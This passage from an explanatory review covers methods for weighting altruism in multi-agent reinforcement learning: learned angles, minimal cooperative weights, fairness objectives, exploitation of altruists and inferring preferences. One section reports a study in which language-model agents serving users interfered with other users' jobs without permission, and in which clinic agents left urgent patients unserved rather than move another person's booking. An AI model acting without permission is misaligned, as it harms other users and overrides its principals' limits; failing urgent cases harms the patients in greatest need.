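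The calculation in the last step is called a meta-gradient because it measures how a change to the learning rule affects what the agents learn. In a simplified version, the cars' own rewards push the policy in one direction and their neighbours' rewards push it in another. The program measures how well each push agrees with the direction that would most help the average car. Suppose the agreement is 2 for own rewards and 1 for neighbours' rewards. The agreement of the combined push is then 2 cos φ + sin φ, which is highest at φ = 26.6°, or w = 0.5. As the policy improves, the two agreements change, and the program adjusts the angle to match.

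Peng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated traffic scenes, each starting with 10 to 40 cars. The table gives the average share of cars that reached their destinations over eight training runs.

| What the cars maximised | Roundabout | Junction | Toll gates | Bottleneck | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 71% | 60% | 83% | 72% | 61% |
| Neighbourhood's mean reward | 66% | 67% | 57% | 72% | 6% |
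| Mean reward of all cars | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mix, with angles fixed around 0° | 62% | 70% | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| Mix, with learned angles | 74% | 79% | 86% | 80% | 65% |

Learned angles did best everywhere. The gain over selfish cars was large at the junction, where cars have to agree on who goes first. At the roundabout it was only three percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

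The cars that maximised everyone's mean reward learned nothing useful. With 40 cars, each car's own result makes up only a fortieth of the average, so the effect of its driving is hard to detect. In OpenAI Five's teams of five, each hero's result made up a fifth of the average, and the system could learn from it. Peng and colleagues' method also relies on the average over all cars, but uses it to adjust only two numbers, the mean and the spread, and can pool every car's experience to do so.

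The comparison with fixed angles is weaker evidence for learning the weight than it seems, because Peng and colleagues tried only one fixed distribution, and it was centred on selfishness. The comparison doesn't show whether learned angles beat a sensible fixed one, such as the angle that did best in the preliminary test.

Training requires the true rewards of every car on the road, although each car later drives using only its own observations. The cars also learned among copies of themselves, not people. In one test, Peng and colleagues used a simple hand-written rule to control some of the vehicles, and their cars coped with these unfamiliar drivers better than selfishly trained cars did.

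Other methods learn a separate weight for each pair of agents. In D3C, by Gemp and colleagues (2022), agents learn a table of how much of each agent's losses the others should bear. According to Willis and colleagues, D3C adjusts the table to improve the worst outcome in which the agents might get stuck. It also favors small shares, so it may stop before reaching the best joint outcome, as it seems to have done in Gemp and colleagues' more complex games. Every agent must reveal its losses. Yi and colleagues' "learning to share" (2022) is less demanding, because agents exchange rewards only with those closest to them and can change the shares during the game. In Li and colleagues' work on roles (2023), agents learn how much reward to give one another, and the resulting orientations define their roles. This method also requires real rewards to share.

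Wang and colleagues (2019) used evolution instead of the gradient. A small network turns the rewards of everyone in the group into an extra reward for each agent. The program keeps the networks whose groups earn the most in total, copies them with random changes, and repeats the process. Evolution can find social terms that no designer would have written down, but the method requires training many groups. It also requires everyone's rewards, both to run the networks and to choose between them.

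These methods are useful on a road where rewards are hidden only if the weight that works in the simulator also works there. A designer could replace the true rewards with estimates, like those made by Mohamed and colleagues' self-referenced agents, but errors in the estimates would affect both the weight and the behaviour.

### Calculating the smallest weight that works

A designer who knows the payoffs may be able to calculate the weight without any training. The selfishness level can be calculated this way for outcomes that no player would want to move away from on their own. Willis and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring reward-swapping contracts to make helping each player's best choice whatever the others do. They look for the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep under such a contract.

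If each of n players keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, the weight on each of them is:

w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s)

Reading s on its own can be misleading. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, a player who helps loses 1 and the others gain 3 in total, divided equally. Two players can each keep 75% of their rewards, ten players can keep 25%, and a hundred can keep only 2.9%. w is 1/3 in every case, so large groups don't need agents that are almost selfless. Their players keep less only because they have to give the same weight to more people.

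Players can keep more of their rewards if they share only with those who can help them. Suppose ten players sit in a circle and each can help only the next one, again at a cost of 1 for a benefit of 3. With equal sharing, they can still keep only 25%. If each player instead gives a quarter of its reward to the one person who can help it, everybody keeps 75%. This difference matters a lot when players transfer real money, but less when a designer is only writing a reward for training, because including the other eight players then requires no actual payments.

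To find the best shares in less regular games, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to a list of conditions. For each player and each combination of the others' choices, one condition requires that the player wouldn't gain by refusing to help. The program finds the shares that meet these conditions and let the player who gives away the most keep as much as possible. With 17 players, this took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each extra player roughly tripled the time. At that rate, 30 players would take more than four years.

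Equal weights can also fail, however altruistic the players are, when the best outcome requires identical players to act differently. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, the group does best if exactly two players cooperate, but identical players with identical weights have no way to decide who should not. Unequal weights can make one arrangement the best choice for everybody, but somebody has to pick that arrangement first. The same problem arises at a motorway merge where exactly one car needs to slow down.

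Calculations like these need a full table of payoffs, which nobody can write down for an orchard or a motorway. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents instead of using a table. They started with one selfish agent and added other selfish agents one at a time. They then made the agents share more of their rewards by raising w in steps from 0.05 to 1, and looked for the smallest weight at which the group's performance was close to its best. This method replaced an earlier one by Willis and Luck (2023) that gave only a qualitative answer.

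The test starts from selfish agents, which have already learned bad habits, so a weight that gets them to cooperate should also work from easier starting points. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if some are left, selfish agents did well in groups of up to four, but groups of five to seven ate every apple and none grew back. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it, while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so an agent gains less from restraint in a larger group.

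The table shows the average total reward for seven agents near the critical weight.

| Weight w on each other agent | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues concluded that the agents needed a weight of about 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Clean Up, where somebody has to clean the river. These weights correspond to selfishness levels of about 0.67 and 1 on Apt and Schäfer's scale. But the two measures aren't strictly comparable, because Willis and colleagues' experiments also test whether selfish agents can learn to reach a good outcome.

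These results also show that agents can cooperate well with a plain weighted sum, even when they give every other agent's reward only half the weight of their own. In similar games, McKee and colleagues (2020) had found that populations that aimed for equal rewards did little better than selfish ones.

The exact weights depend on a statistical choice. Willis and colleagues accepted a weight if its total was not significantly worse than the best one at a 10% threshold. In Clean Up, w = 0.4 failed with a p-value of 0.06. It would have passed at the more common 5% threshold, and the estimate would have been 0.4 instead of 0.5. With only five training runs per weight, the test could also miss real differences. When agents started from policies they had learned alone, and so had no habit of competing, they needed slightly lower weights but took longer to cooperate.

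Increasing altruism beyond the critical weight didn't help. In both games, agents did better at that weight than when they gave everyone's rewards equal weight. Willis and colleagues suggest that a more selfish agent can more easily see the effects of its own actions. OpenAI gave the same reason for starting with low team spirit.

The third game Willis and colleagues tested, Externality Mushrooms, did not need altruism. An agent can eat red mushrooms, which reward only itself, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones, although the game looks like a social dilemma. Agents that started learning in a full group of five ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. The agents discovered the advantage of green ones only when players were added gradually. A designer who saw only the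 first result might have added a social term to the reward when the agents needed better training.

### Copying people

A designer could also measure how much people care about one another and give the agents the same weight. This avoids having to decide what the right amount of altruism is. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried this with data from an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 gamble. Sometimes they chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, they rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

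Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves, compared with when the partner had made it. They treated the difference, 1.118 points, as a measure of guilt. Then they trained pairs of agents on a similar task with this reward for whoever was choosing:

reward = own payment − w × partner's shortfall

The second term applies only when the agent gambles and the partner gets less than the gamble's average payment. The table shows how the agents behaved.

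| Guilt weight w | Safe choices | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| People | 48.4% | – |

The agents with the human weight came closest to human behaviour, but this is poor evidence that the weight is right. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16, including zero, which would mean no guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result isn't statistically significant and treat the weight as a starting point. They also trained the agents only once at each weight, so some of the difference between w = 1 and w = 1.118 may be due to chance.

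An even bigger problem is that the 1.118 is measured in points on a happiness scale, but in the agents' reward it multiplies a payment. If the experimenters had asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have gambled almost as often as the selfish ones. The close match with human behaviour therefore looks like a coincidence. A more reliable way to copy people would be to choose the weight that best reproduces their decisions, though this would be another search.

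Even an accurate copy of human behavior might not be what a designer wants. The agents that behaved most like people also had the lowest total return. People's choices reflect habits, mistakes and a dislike of risk, as well as how much they care about a partner.

### When the designer doesn't know who will be on the road

All these methods find a weight for a particular group of agents. A self-driving car may meet cautious drivers in one town and aggressive ones in the next, and the best weight may not be the same for both. Suppose simulations gave the following average delays, in seconds per vehicle, for three weights in two kinds of traffic. (The numbers are invented.)

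| Weight w | Cautious drivers | Aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

A designer who knows how common each kind of traffic is can choose the weight with the lowest average delay. If 80% of traffic is cautious, the best weight is w = 0.2, with an average delay of 4 seconds, and if 50% is cautious, it is w = 0.5, with an average delay of 5.5 seconds. Toghi and colleagues in effect chose for the average, since they tested every angle among simulated drivers whose orientations followed a measured distribution. A weight chosen this way may not be the best one if the distribution doesn't match real traffic.

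If the designer doesn't know how common each kind of driver is, the safest choice is the weight with the best worst case, here w = 1, which never causes a delay of more than 6 seconds. Willis and colleagues apply the same principle when they require helping to be the best choice whatever the other players do. In cautious traffic, however, w = 1 delays everyone by 4 unnecessary seconds. A compromise is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the extra delay compared with the best weight for the traffic the car actually meets. The largest regret is 6 seconds at w = 0.2, 4 at w = 1 and 2 at w = 0.5. Both rules cover only the kinds of driver that the designer thought to simulate.

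The car could also adapt, using w = 0.2 among cautious drivers and w = 1 among aggressive ones. A policy that takes its angle as an input, like the one in Peng and colleagues' preliminary test, could do this without retraining. If 80% of traffic is cautious, a car that always recognised the traffic correctly would have an average delay of 2.8 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the best fixed weight. It would have to be right more than about 73% of the time to beat the fixed weight. That may be achievable when judging a whole town's traffic over several days, but it is much harder when judging a single driver during a merge. Adapting would also make the car most generous to the most aggressive drivers, giving them a reason to stay aggressive.

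## Who pays for cooperation, and who can exploit it?

A car that is most generous to the most aggressive drivers leaves its own passengers worse off so that everyone else can travel smoothly. Designers choose the altruism weight using scores such as total reward or the share of successful merges, which don't show this loss.

### Altruists who leave the eating to others

McKee and colleagues trained 12 populations per game in which every agent had the same target angle, and 80 in which the angles varied around an average. They scored equality from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same. The table shows some of their results.

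| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

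The entirely altruistic populations had the highest total reward in HarvestPatch and by far the lowest equality. Their equality score of 0.29 is roughly what a population would get if 29% of its agents shared all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. In Cleanup, the altruists were more equal than four of the other seven kinds of population, but those four earned almost nothing, so how they divided it hardly matters.

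An agent with a target of 90° aims for an outcome in which the others get all the reward and it gets none. The agents in a population can't all achieve this, because some of them have to eat the apples. Most agents settled into serving the group, while a few specialised in eating. McKee and colleagues point out that agents in uniform populations can keep such roles even when their group changes completely. A randomly drawn group might therefore contain many cleaners but no agents that eat.

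The median agent earned about 1.8 times as much in mixed populations as in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 3.4 times as much in Cleanup. However, McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations with that average angle may have done well because their target was less extreme rather than because their angles varied. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, variety made little difference. In Cleanup, a wider spread of angles had no significant effect on the median agent's return.

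Agents in mixed populations also don't share the work evenly. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game and found that agents with higher targets cleaned more in Cleanup and left the last apple in a patch uneaten more often in HarvestPatch. For every extra degree in an agent's target, its actual angle rose by about 1.5° in HarvestPatch and 2.1° in Cleanup, so the most altruistic agents earned the least compared with their groups.

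Madhushani, McKee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a plain weighted sum of the agent's own reward and the others' mean reward in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023). They trained five agents with angles from −15° to 90° on Externality Mushrooms. Agents with low angles mostly ate red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, while agents with high angles ate more green and blue ones. A blue mushroom rewards everyone except the agent that eats it, and freezes that agent for 15 steps. Both studies used every agent's true reward.

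### Sharing the work as well as the apples

One remedy is inequity aversion, which in its original form also requires everyone's true rewards. Wei and colleagues compared it with their own combination of altruism and fairness. Two agents played a hard version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The researchers trained each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. In the last column, 0 means one agent did all the cleaning and 1 means both did the same amount.

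| What each agent maximised | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per episode | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 120 | 0 |
| Mean of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 180 | 0 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 140 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 310 | 0.74 |

Agents that counted each other's rewards equally cleaned almost as much in total as Wei and colleagues' agents, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other took nearly all the apples. Sharing the work also produced about 60% more reward per unit of cleaning. When the beam worked normally, both of Wei and colleagues' agents cleaned in six runs out of ten, compared with three for inequity aversion, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

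Giving the partner's return more weight made the agents clean more, but when the weight on their own return became very small, one agent again did most of the cleaning. A stronger preference for fairness spread the cleaning and the rewards more evenly but barely changed the total amount of cleaning. The successful agents put 70% of the weight on their partner's return, so w was about 2.3, and added a moderate concern for fairness. Wei and colleagues calculate all this from both agents' true returns.

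The other game, Harvest, shows why equality is a poor goal by itself. Selfish agents had the highest equality score of any method, 0.99, because both helped to strip the orchard. But they earned 490 per episode, while agents with combined preferences earned 720 with an equality score of 0.96.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus w times the sum of the logarithms of the others' returns. The logarithms build in fairness because each gain counts relative to what its recipient already has, so an extra apple counts about ten times as much for an agent with two apples as for one with twenty.

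In a Prisoner's Dilemma, using logarithms of payoffs can lower w, the weight each player must put on the other's payoff for cooperation to be stable. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate, and a player who refuses while the other cooperates gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. With a plain weighted sum, w must be at least 1, because refusing gives one player 2 more and leaves the other with 2 less. With logarithms, w needs to be only log(5/3)/log(3/1), or about 0.47, because the other player would lose two thirds of its payoff. But if both players also get 10 for taking part, the threshold rises to 0.86, even though refusing changes their payoffs by the same amounts, because this objective, like Nash welfare, depends on where zero is.

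Xu and colleagues tested their fair objective on Cleanup with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. At w = 1, agents trained with this objective collected about 120 apples per episode, divided fairly evenly. Agents that maximised the plain sum of returns collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of fairness, because Xu and colleagues tried the plain sum only at w = 1. Their method did worst at that weight and best at 0.7, and Willis and colleagues had found that a plain sum worked well in Cleanup at w = 0.5. Apples also grew back so fast that seven agents could hardly exhaust them. The method needs an estimate of every agent's future returns, which the training program learns from the agents' true rewards.

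### When equal treatment is unfair

Comparing rewards can mislead agents that differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three, so an inequity-averse agent would treat the betrayer as the victim.

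Demir and colleagues found similar mistakes in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Inequity aversion penalized the low earners so heavily for earning less that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With McKee and colleagues' social term, which here rewarded agents for earning about as much as the rest, the low earners used their beam mainly on high earners. The beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, so hitting a high earner narrows the gap even if that agent has done nothing wrong.

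Their correction compares each agent with its own record:

score = (running total − lowest total so far) / (highest total so far − lowest total so far)

The social term then uses these scores instead of the raw totals. A designer can also give agents that have more effect on the environment a stronger social term. Each agent sees how well the agents in view are doing and asks them for their latest information about the rest, which avoids a central record of rewards. The agents still need one another's true rewards, but only locally.

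With these changes, low earners in Harvest no longer singled out high earners. In Coins, a two-agent game in which taking the other agent's coin lowers that agent's reward by more than it raises the taker's, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. Selfish agents took every coin and averaged about zero reward. The corrected methods also did better when agents earned the same but differed in ability, for instance when half had a wider beam.

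However, this correction can hide exploitation. An agent whose running total has never risen above 2 gets a full score when it reaches 2, just like an agent that reaches its own record of 20, even if the first agent is poor because the others exploit it. The method works best when the designer knows that differences in reward come from the agents' circumstances.

### Helping someone who never helps back

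All these repairs assume that every agent has some concern for the others. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an altruist with w = 0.5 that keeps meeting a selfish partner loses 1 per round, while the partner gains 3. If the partner started to help, it would lose 1 per round and gain nothing, because the altruist helps anyway. More training won't solve this, since each agent is already maximizing its own reward.

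Another experiment by Madhushani and colleagues shows that whether altruism invites exploitation depends on the game. In each of three repeated games, they trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, stopped their learning, and then trained a selfish newcomer to play against them.

| Game | What the selfish newcomer learned |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Cooperate with cooperators and refuse with refusers |
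| Chicken | Refuse with cooperators and cooperate with refusers |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always refuse |

In the stag hunt, altruistic partners gave even a selfish newcomer a reason to cooperate. In Chicken, they took that reason away, because an agent can safely refuse if somebody else is sure to give way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the four trained agents either always cooperated or always refused, so the newcomer had nothing to gain from cooperating with any of them. These agents had some altruism built in, but had not learned to make their help depend on how others behaved.

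### Gifts for those who help

An agent can protect itself by being generous only to partners who are useful to it. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, call their version LASE. Each agent gives away part of its reward, and decides how much to give each partner as follows:

1. It estimates its own future reward given what everyone has just done.
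2. It predicts how likely the partner was to choose each possible action, by imagining what the partner can see.
3. It calculates the future reward it would have expected on average over those actions, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
4. If the partner's actual action was better than this average, it gives the partner a share of its reward in proportion to the difference. Otherwise, it gives nothing.

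In a group of four, a partner might either clean the river, which makes the agent's future reward 10, or eat apples, which makes it 4. If the agent thinks both are equally likely, it expects 7. When the partner cleans, the partner's share is the surprise of 3 divided by the range of 6, then by the three partners, which gives 1/6. If the agent had been 90% sure that the partner would clean, the share would be only 1/30. The formula can therefore reward a usually selfish partner more than a reliable one for the same good deed. But in a test with three hand-programmed partners, the agent still gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that never did.

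LASE needs to see the others' actions but not their rewards. It also needs a way to transfer reward, which is easier to arrange between two programs than between a car and a human driver. Unlike an altruistic reward, LASE's gifts give the partner an incentive to help the agent, while the agent still maximises only what it keeps plus what it receives. A selfish learner that keeps all its own reward and receives a fifth of the agent's has, in effect, w = 0.2 towards the agent.

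This may explain a result from Cleanup, where Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent with three selfish learners and compared it with an agent that maximised the group's total reward. Both raised the total to a similar level, whereas four selfish learners earned almost nothing. But the agent that maximised the total did all the cleaning itself and ate no apples. The LASE agent's gifts led one selfish learner to clean, and the LASE agent gathered apples with the other two.

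When all four agents used LASE, one again did all the cleaning, but gifts from the other three made up for much of its loss. Equality was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for four agents that maximised total reward. Those agents collected more, however. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents each cooperated about 93% of the time.

The selfish partners in these tests could learn, so gifts could change their behaviour. Against a partner that never changes, LASE can only limit its losses. Punishment, the opposite approach, has the same limit. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) train each agent to recognise which actions by others would hurt it most, then let it give up some of its own reward to penalise agents that take them. If the penalties don't reduce the harmful actions, the agent penalises less often.

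In a public goods game, five players can each pay 1 into a pot that is tripled and split equally. A player gets back 0.6 of what it pays in, so contributing costs it 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a player who contributes nothing, a fine above 0.1 should be enough to make contributing the better choice. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more led to full cooperation, even when imposing one cost the punisher up to 1.4.

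Easing off on fines made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped misbehaving. In the coin game, their total reward was 24.63 with easing off and 24.62 without it. It mattered against a partner programmed always to refuse, where an agent without it kept giving up reward to impose fines that had no effect. Tang and colleagues' totals leave out both the fines and the reward agents gave up to impose them, so they don't show how much enforcement reduced the group's reward. Like LASE, the method needs to observe other agents' actions but not their rewards.

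### Caring only about neighbours

Designers often limit an agent's concern to others nearby, and this also affects who pays. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, connected groups of 5 to 20 agents in networks and rewarded each agent for its own apples plus those of particular neighbours. The neighbours' rewards were the true ones. In Cleanup, the same patterns appeared in networks of different shapes:

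| Whom agents care about | Who cleans | Who does best |
|---|---|---|
| All direct neighbours | An agent with the most connections | Agents with few neighbours to care about |
| Only neighbours who are also connected to each other | Some members of these close groups | Agents outside the groups |
| Neighbours on the way to the most central agent | Various other agents | The most central agent |

The clearest case is a star network, in which four agents each care only about a fifth agent in the centre, and the central agent cares about all four. The central agent did nothing but clean in all five training runs and earned the least. The reward adds up the neighbours' apples, so the central agent put four times as much total weight on others as any other agent did. Using the neighbours' mean reward would remove that difference, though Gao and Ventresca didn't test this.

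In close groups, some members did almost nothing but clean and others almost nothing but harvest. Outsiders did no cleaning but still ate the apples that grew. Similarly, if a fleet of cars rewarded only for helping one another kept traffic flowing for everyone, cars outside the fleet would benefit without contributing.

In Harvest, the most altruistic agents, those with the most connections, often ended up using the beam more than most others, although each shot reduced their own reward by 1. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment of agents that were depleting the neighbours' apples. In the star network, the central agent learned to use the beam this way in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents attacked one another indiscriminately, and the group's total reward was lower than in any other network.

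### Is the loss worth accepting?

A designer who cares only about total welfare might not mind if others exploit an altruist. In the 100-round donation game, an altruist loses 100 to a selfish partner who gains 300, so their combined payoff is 200, compared with zero for two selfish agents.

This is a good argument if nothing the altruist does could change its partner's behavior. But an agent that helps first and then copies its partner's last move gives a selfish partner a reason to help. The total is 400 if the partner responds by helping throughout, and 2 if it never helps, because the agent then helps only once. Even a designer who counts only the total should therefore prefer the copier if more than about half of selfish partners would respond to it, and unconditional help otherwise.

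A self-driving car merging on a motorway meets each driver for only a few seconds, so it has little chance to teach a particular driver anything. But drivers in general can learn that cars of a certain make always brake, and cut in front of them more often. Results from the first months on the road might therefore understate how much these cars lose by being altruistic.

The total must also rise. In Brown's three-road network, the altruistic fleet almost doubled its own travel time without saving the selfish drivers any time.

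Another problem is that owners may be able to choose whether their agents are altruistic. Helping lowers an agent's payoff by c however many of the others are altruists, so if owners switch to whatever serves them best, the altruists disappear and the total payoff falls to zero. A company that runs its own fleet, or a regulator that sets the rules for all cars, can keep the cars altruistic and accept the loss. A manufacturer has a much weaker case for selling altruistic cars to private buyers unless it compensates them.

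### Agents that speak for their users

Paliskara and colleagues tested language-model agents that each served a different user. They varied the agents' instructions and roles but not the rewards used to train them, so their results show how agents with ordinary training divide costs, but not how a mixed reward would affect that division.

The division depended heavily on the model. In the test with a shared computing budget, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen interfered with other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. A user whose agent never interferes may well lose jobs to users whose agents do. This comparison doesn't measure that risk because Paliskara and colleagues didn't mix models in it.

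Separate agents also failed to carry out some of their users' generous requests. In one test, personal assistants arranged group meals and shared accommodation, and one user made a special request, sometimes a generous one such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. A single agent serving the whole group honoured the special request about twice as often as a team of separate agents did.

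In another test, each patient of a fully booked clinic had an agent. An urgent patient could be seen in time only if an agent moved somebody's routine appointment, then rebooked and told that person. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving anyone. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. This looks more like reluctance to inconvenience a third person than selfishness, and the harm fell on the patients in greatest need.

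Missing information was only part of the cause. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them for 80% of the patients Opus 5's team failed and 47% of those Sonnet 5's team failed. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the urgent patient was seen in time and the other patient got a new appointment in 95.3% of cases with Opus 5, up from 70.5%, and in 91.8% with Sonnet 5, up from 65.3%. Single agents without the instructions had achieved this in 84.3% and 74.2% of cases, respectively.

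## Is it better to infer the others' preferences?

An agent that gives way to everybody loses out to people who never give way in return. If it could work out how selfish each person was, it could protect itself. It could also help people get what they want, rather than what its designer assumed they want. The main tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour.

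### Working back from behaviour to reward

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Ng and Russell's two reasons, from 2000, for studying how to infer rewards from behaviour. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward that would lead them to behave well. A reward is often a shorter description of behaviour than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can also apply to new situations. For example, a driver who wants to reach a particular exit will take a detour if the road is closed, even if no recording of their driving includes a detour.

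Most methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistent the person is. If slowing down is worth 1 more to a driver than keeping her speed, she slows down 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. These methods then search for rewards that make the recorded choices likely.

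Many different rewards can fit the same choices. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it is attracted to B or because it is repelled by A. Interactions between agents add another ambiguity. *DIML* (2026) notes that many sets of rewards can explain the same equilibrium. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from animals' social behaviour, notes that single-agent methods have trouble separating what an animal prefers from how it responds to others.

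Suppose a driver often slows down near slip roads. Perhaps she cares about merging drivers, or perhaps she just enjoys a gentle pace. Her reward from slowing down is:

t − 1 + wb

Here 1 is the time she loses, t is how much she enjoys the slower pace, b is the merging driver's gain and w is her altruism weight. If b = 3, β = 1 and she slows down 73% of the time, the sum t + wb − 1 must be about 1. That fits a driver with w = 0.67 who doesn't enjoy the slower pace (t = 0), but also an entirely selfish driver (w = 0) with t = 2. More recordings of identical merges won't show which of the two she is.

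A different partner will. If she slows down only half the time for someone who would gain 1, the sum in that case is 0, and the two equations together give w = 0.5 and t = 0.5. A driver who only enjoyed the pace would have slowed down 73% of the time for both. (She might also want to look generous. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) suggests that a model of how people infer each other's preferences could be extended to such motives.)

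### Watching the same agent in different groups

In this example, the observer already knew what each merging driver stood to gain. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tackle the harder case where everybody's wants and everybody's altruism are hidden. In a group of n agents, they assume that agent i maximises:

rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ

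The sum runs over the other agents. Each r is an agent's intrinsic reward, meaning what it wants for itself, and λᵢ is agent i's altruism level, which is negative for spiteful agents. The altruism weight w on each of the other agents is therefore λᵢ/(n − 1).

Watching one group is not enough to recover the intrinsic rewards, even if the observer knows every λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent appears in two groups, and behaviour differs enough between the groups, the observer can recover each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. An observer who overestimates an agent's altruism can still fit its behaviour in one group by changing the estimate of what that agent enjoys. But the change needed depends on what the agent's partners want, so a change that works in one group fails in another. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. For example, if three people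 work in pairs, each person appears in two of the three possible pairs.

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the agents' policies and of β. It also assumes away the problem of measuring different agents' rewards in the same units, by taking all agents to be equally consistent. If one agent makes the same choice more reliably than another, it may care more about the outcome or just make fewer mistakes. Doubling the estimated size of that agent's rewards halves another agent's estimated concern for it.

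With limited recordings, Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible rewards and altruism levels and favours those that fit the data. They try two methods. The direct method calculates the equilibrium that each candidate set of rewards would produce, then checks how likely the recorded actions are in that equilibrium. The policy-based method estimates the agents' policies from the recordings, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a sensible response to the others.

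The policy-based method requires much less computation. It also avoids a problem that arises when a game has more than one equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the equilibrium as unique, but if two drivers each gain 1 by choosing the same side of the road, there are three equilibria of this kind once β exceeds 2, and the direct method could compare the recordings with the wrong one.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the methods on random three-player games with 512 states, then in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. One chef wanted to deliver meals, one to cook them, and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful. They inferred the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used these rewards at a chosen level of altruism. The last column shows how much the remaining chef's results differed from those with a partner that knew the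 true rewards. In the middle column, 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error, random games | Error in chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | Several | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Policy-based | One | 0.352 | 0.330 |
| Direct | Several | 0.040 | Not tested |
| Direct | One | 0.059 | Not tested |
| MAMQL (earlier method) | One | 0.855 | 0.450 |
| MAAIRL (earlier method) | One | 3.313 | Not tested |
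| Copying the chefs' behaviour | One | – | 0.548 |

Seeing several groups reduced the policy-based method's errors by more than 90%, with the same total amount of data. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group but became unreliable in four-player games.

With the earlier method, MAMQL, making the AI partner in the kitchen more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. If an agent mistakes a chef's spite for a wish to block the cooking pot, it will help block the pot.

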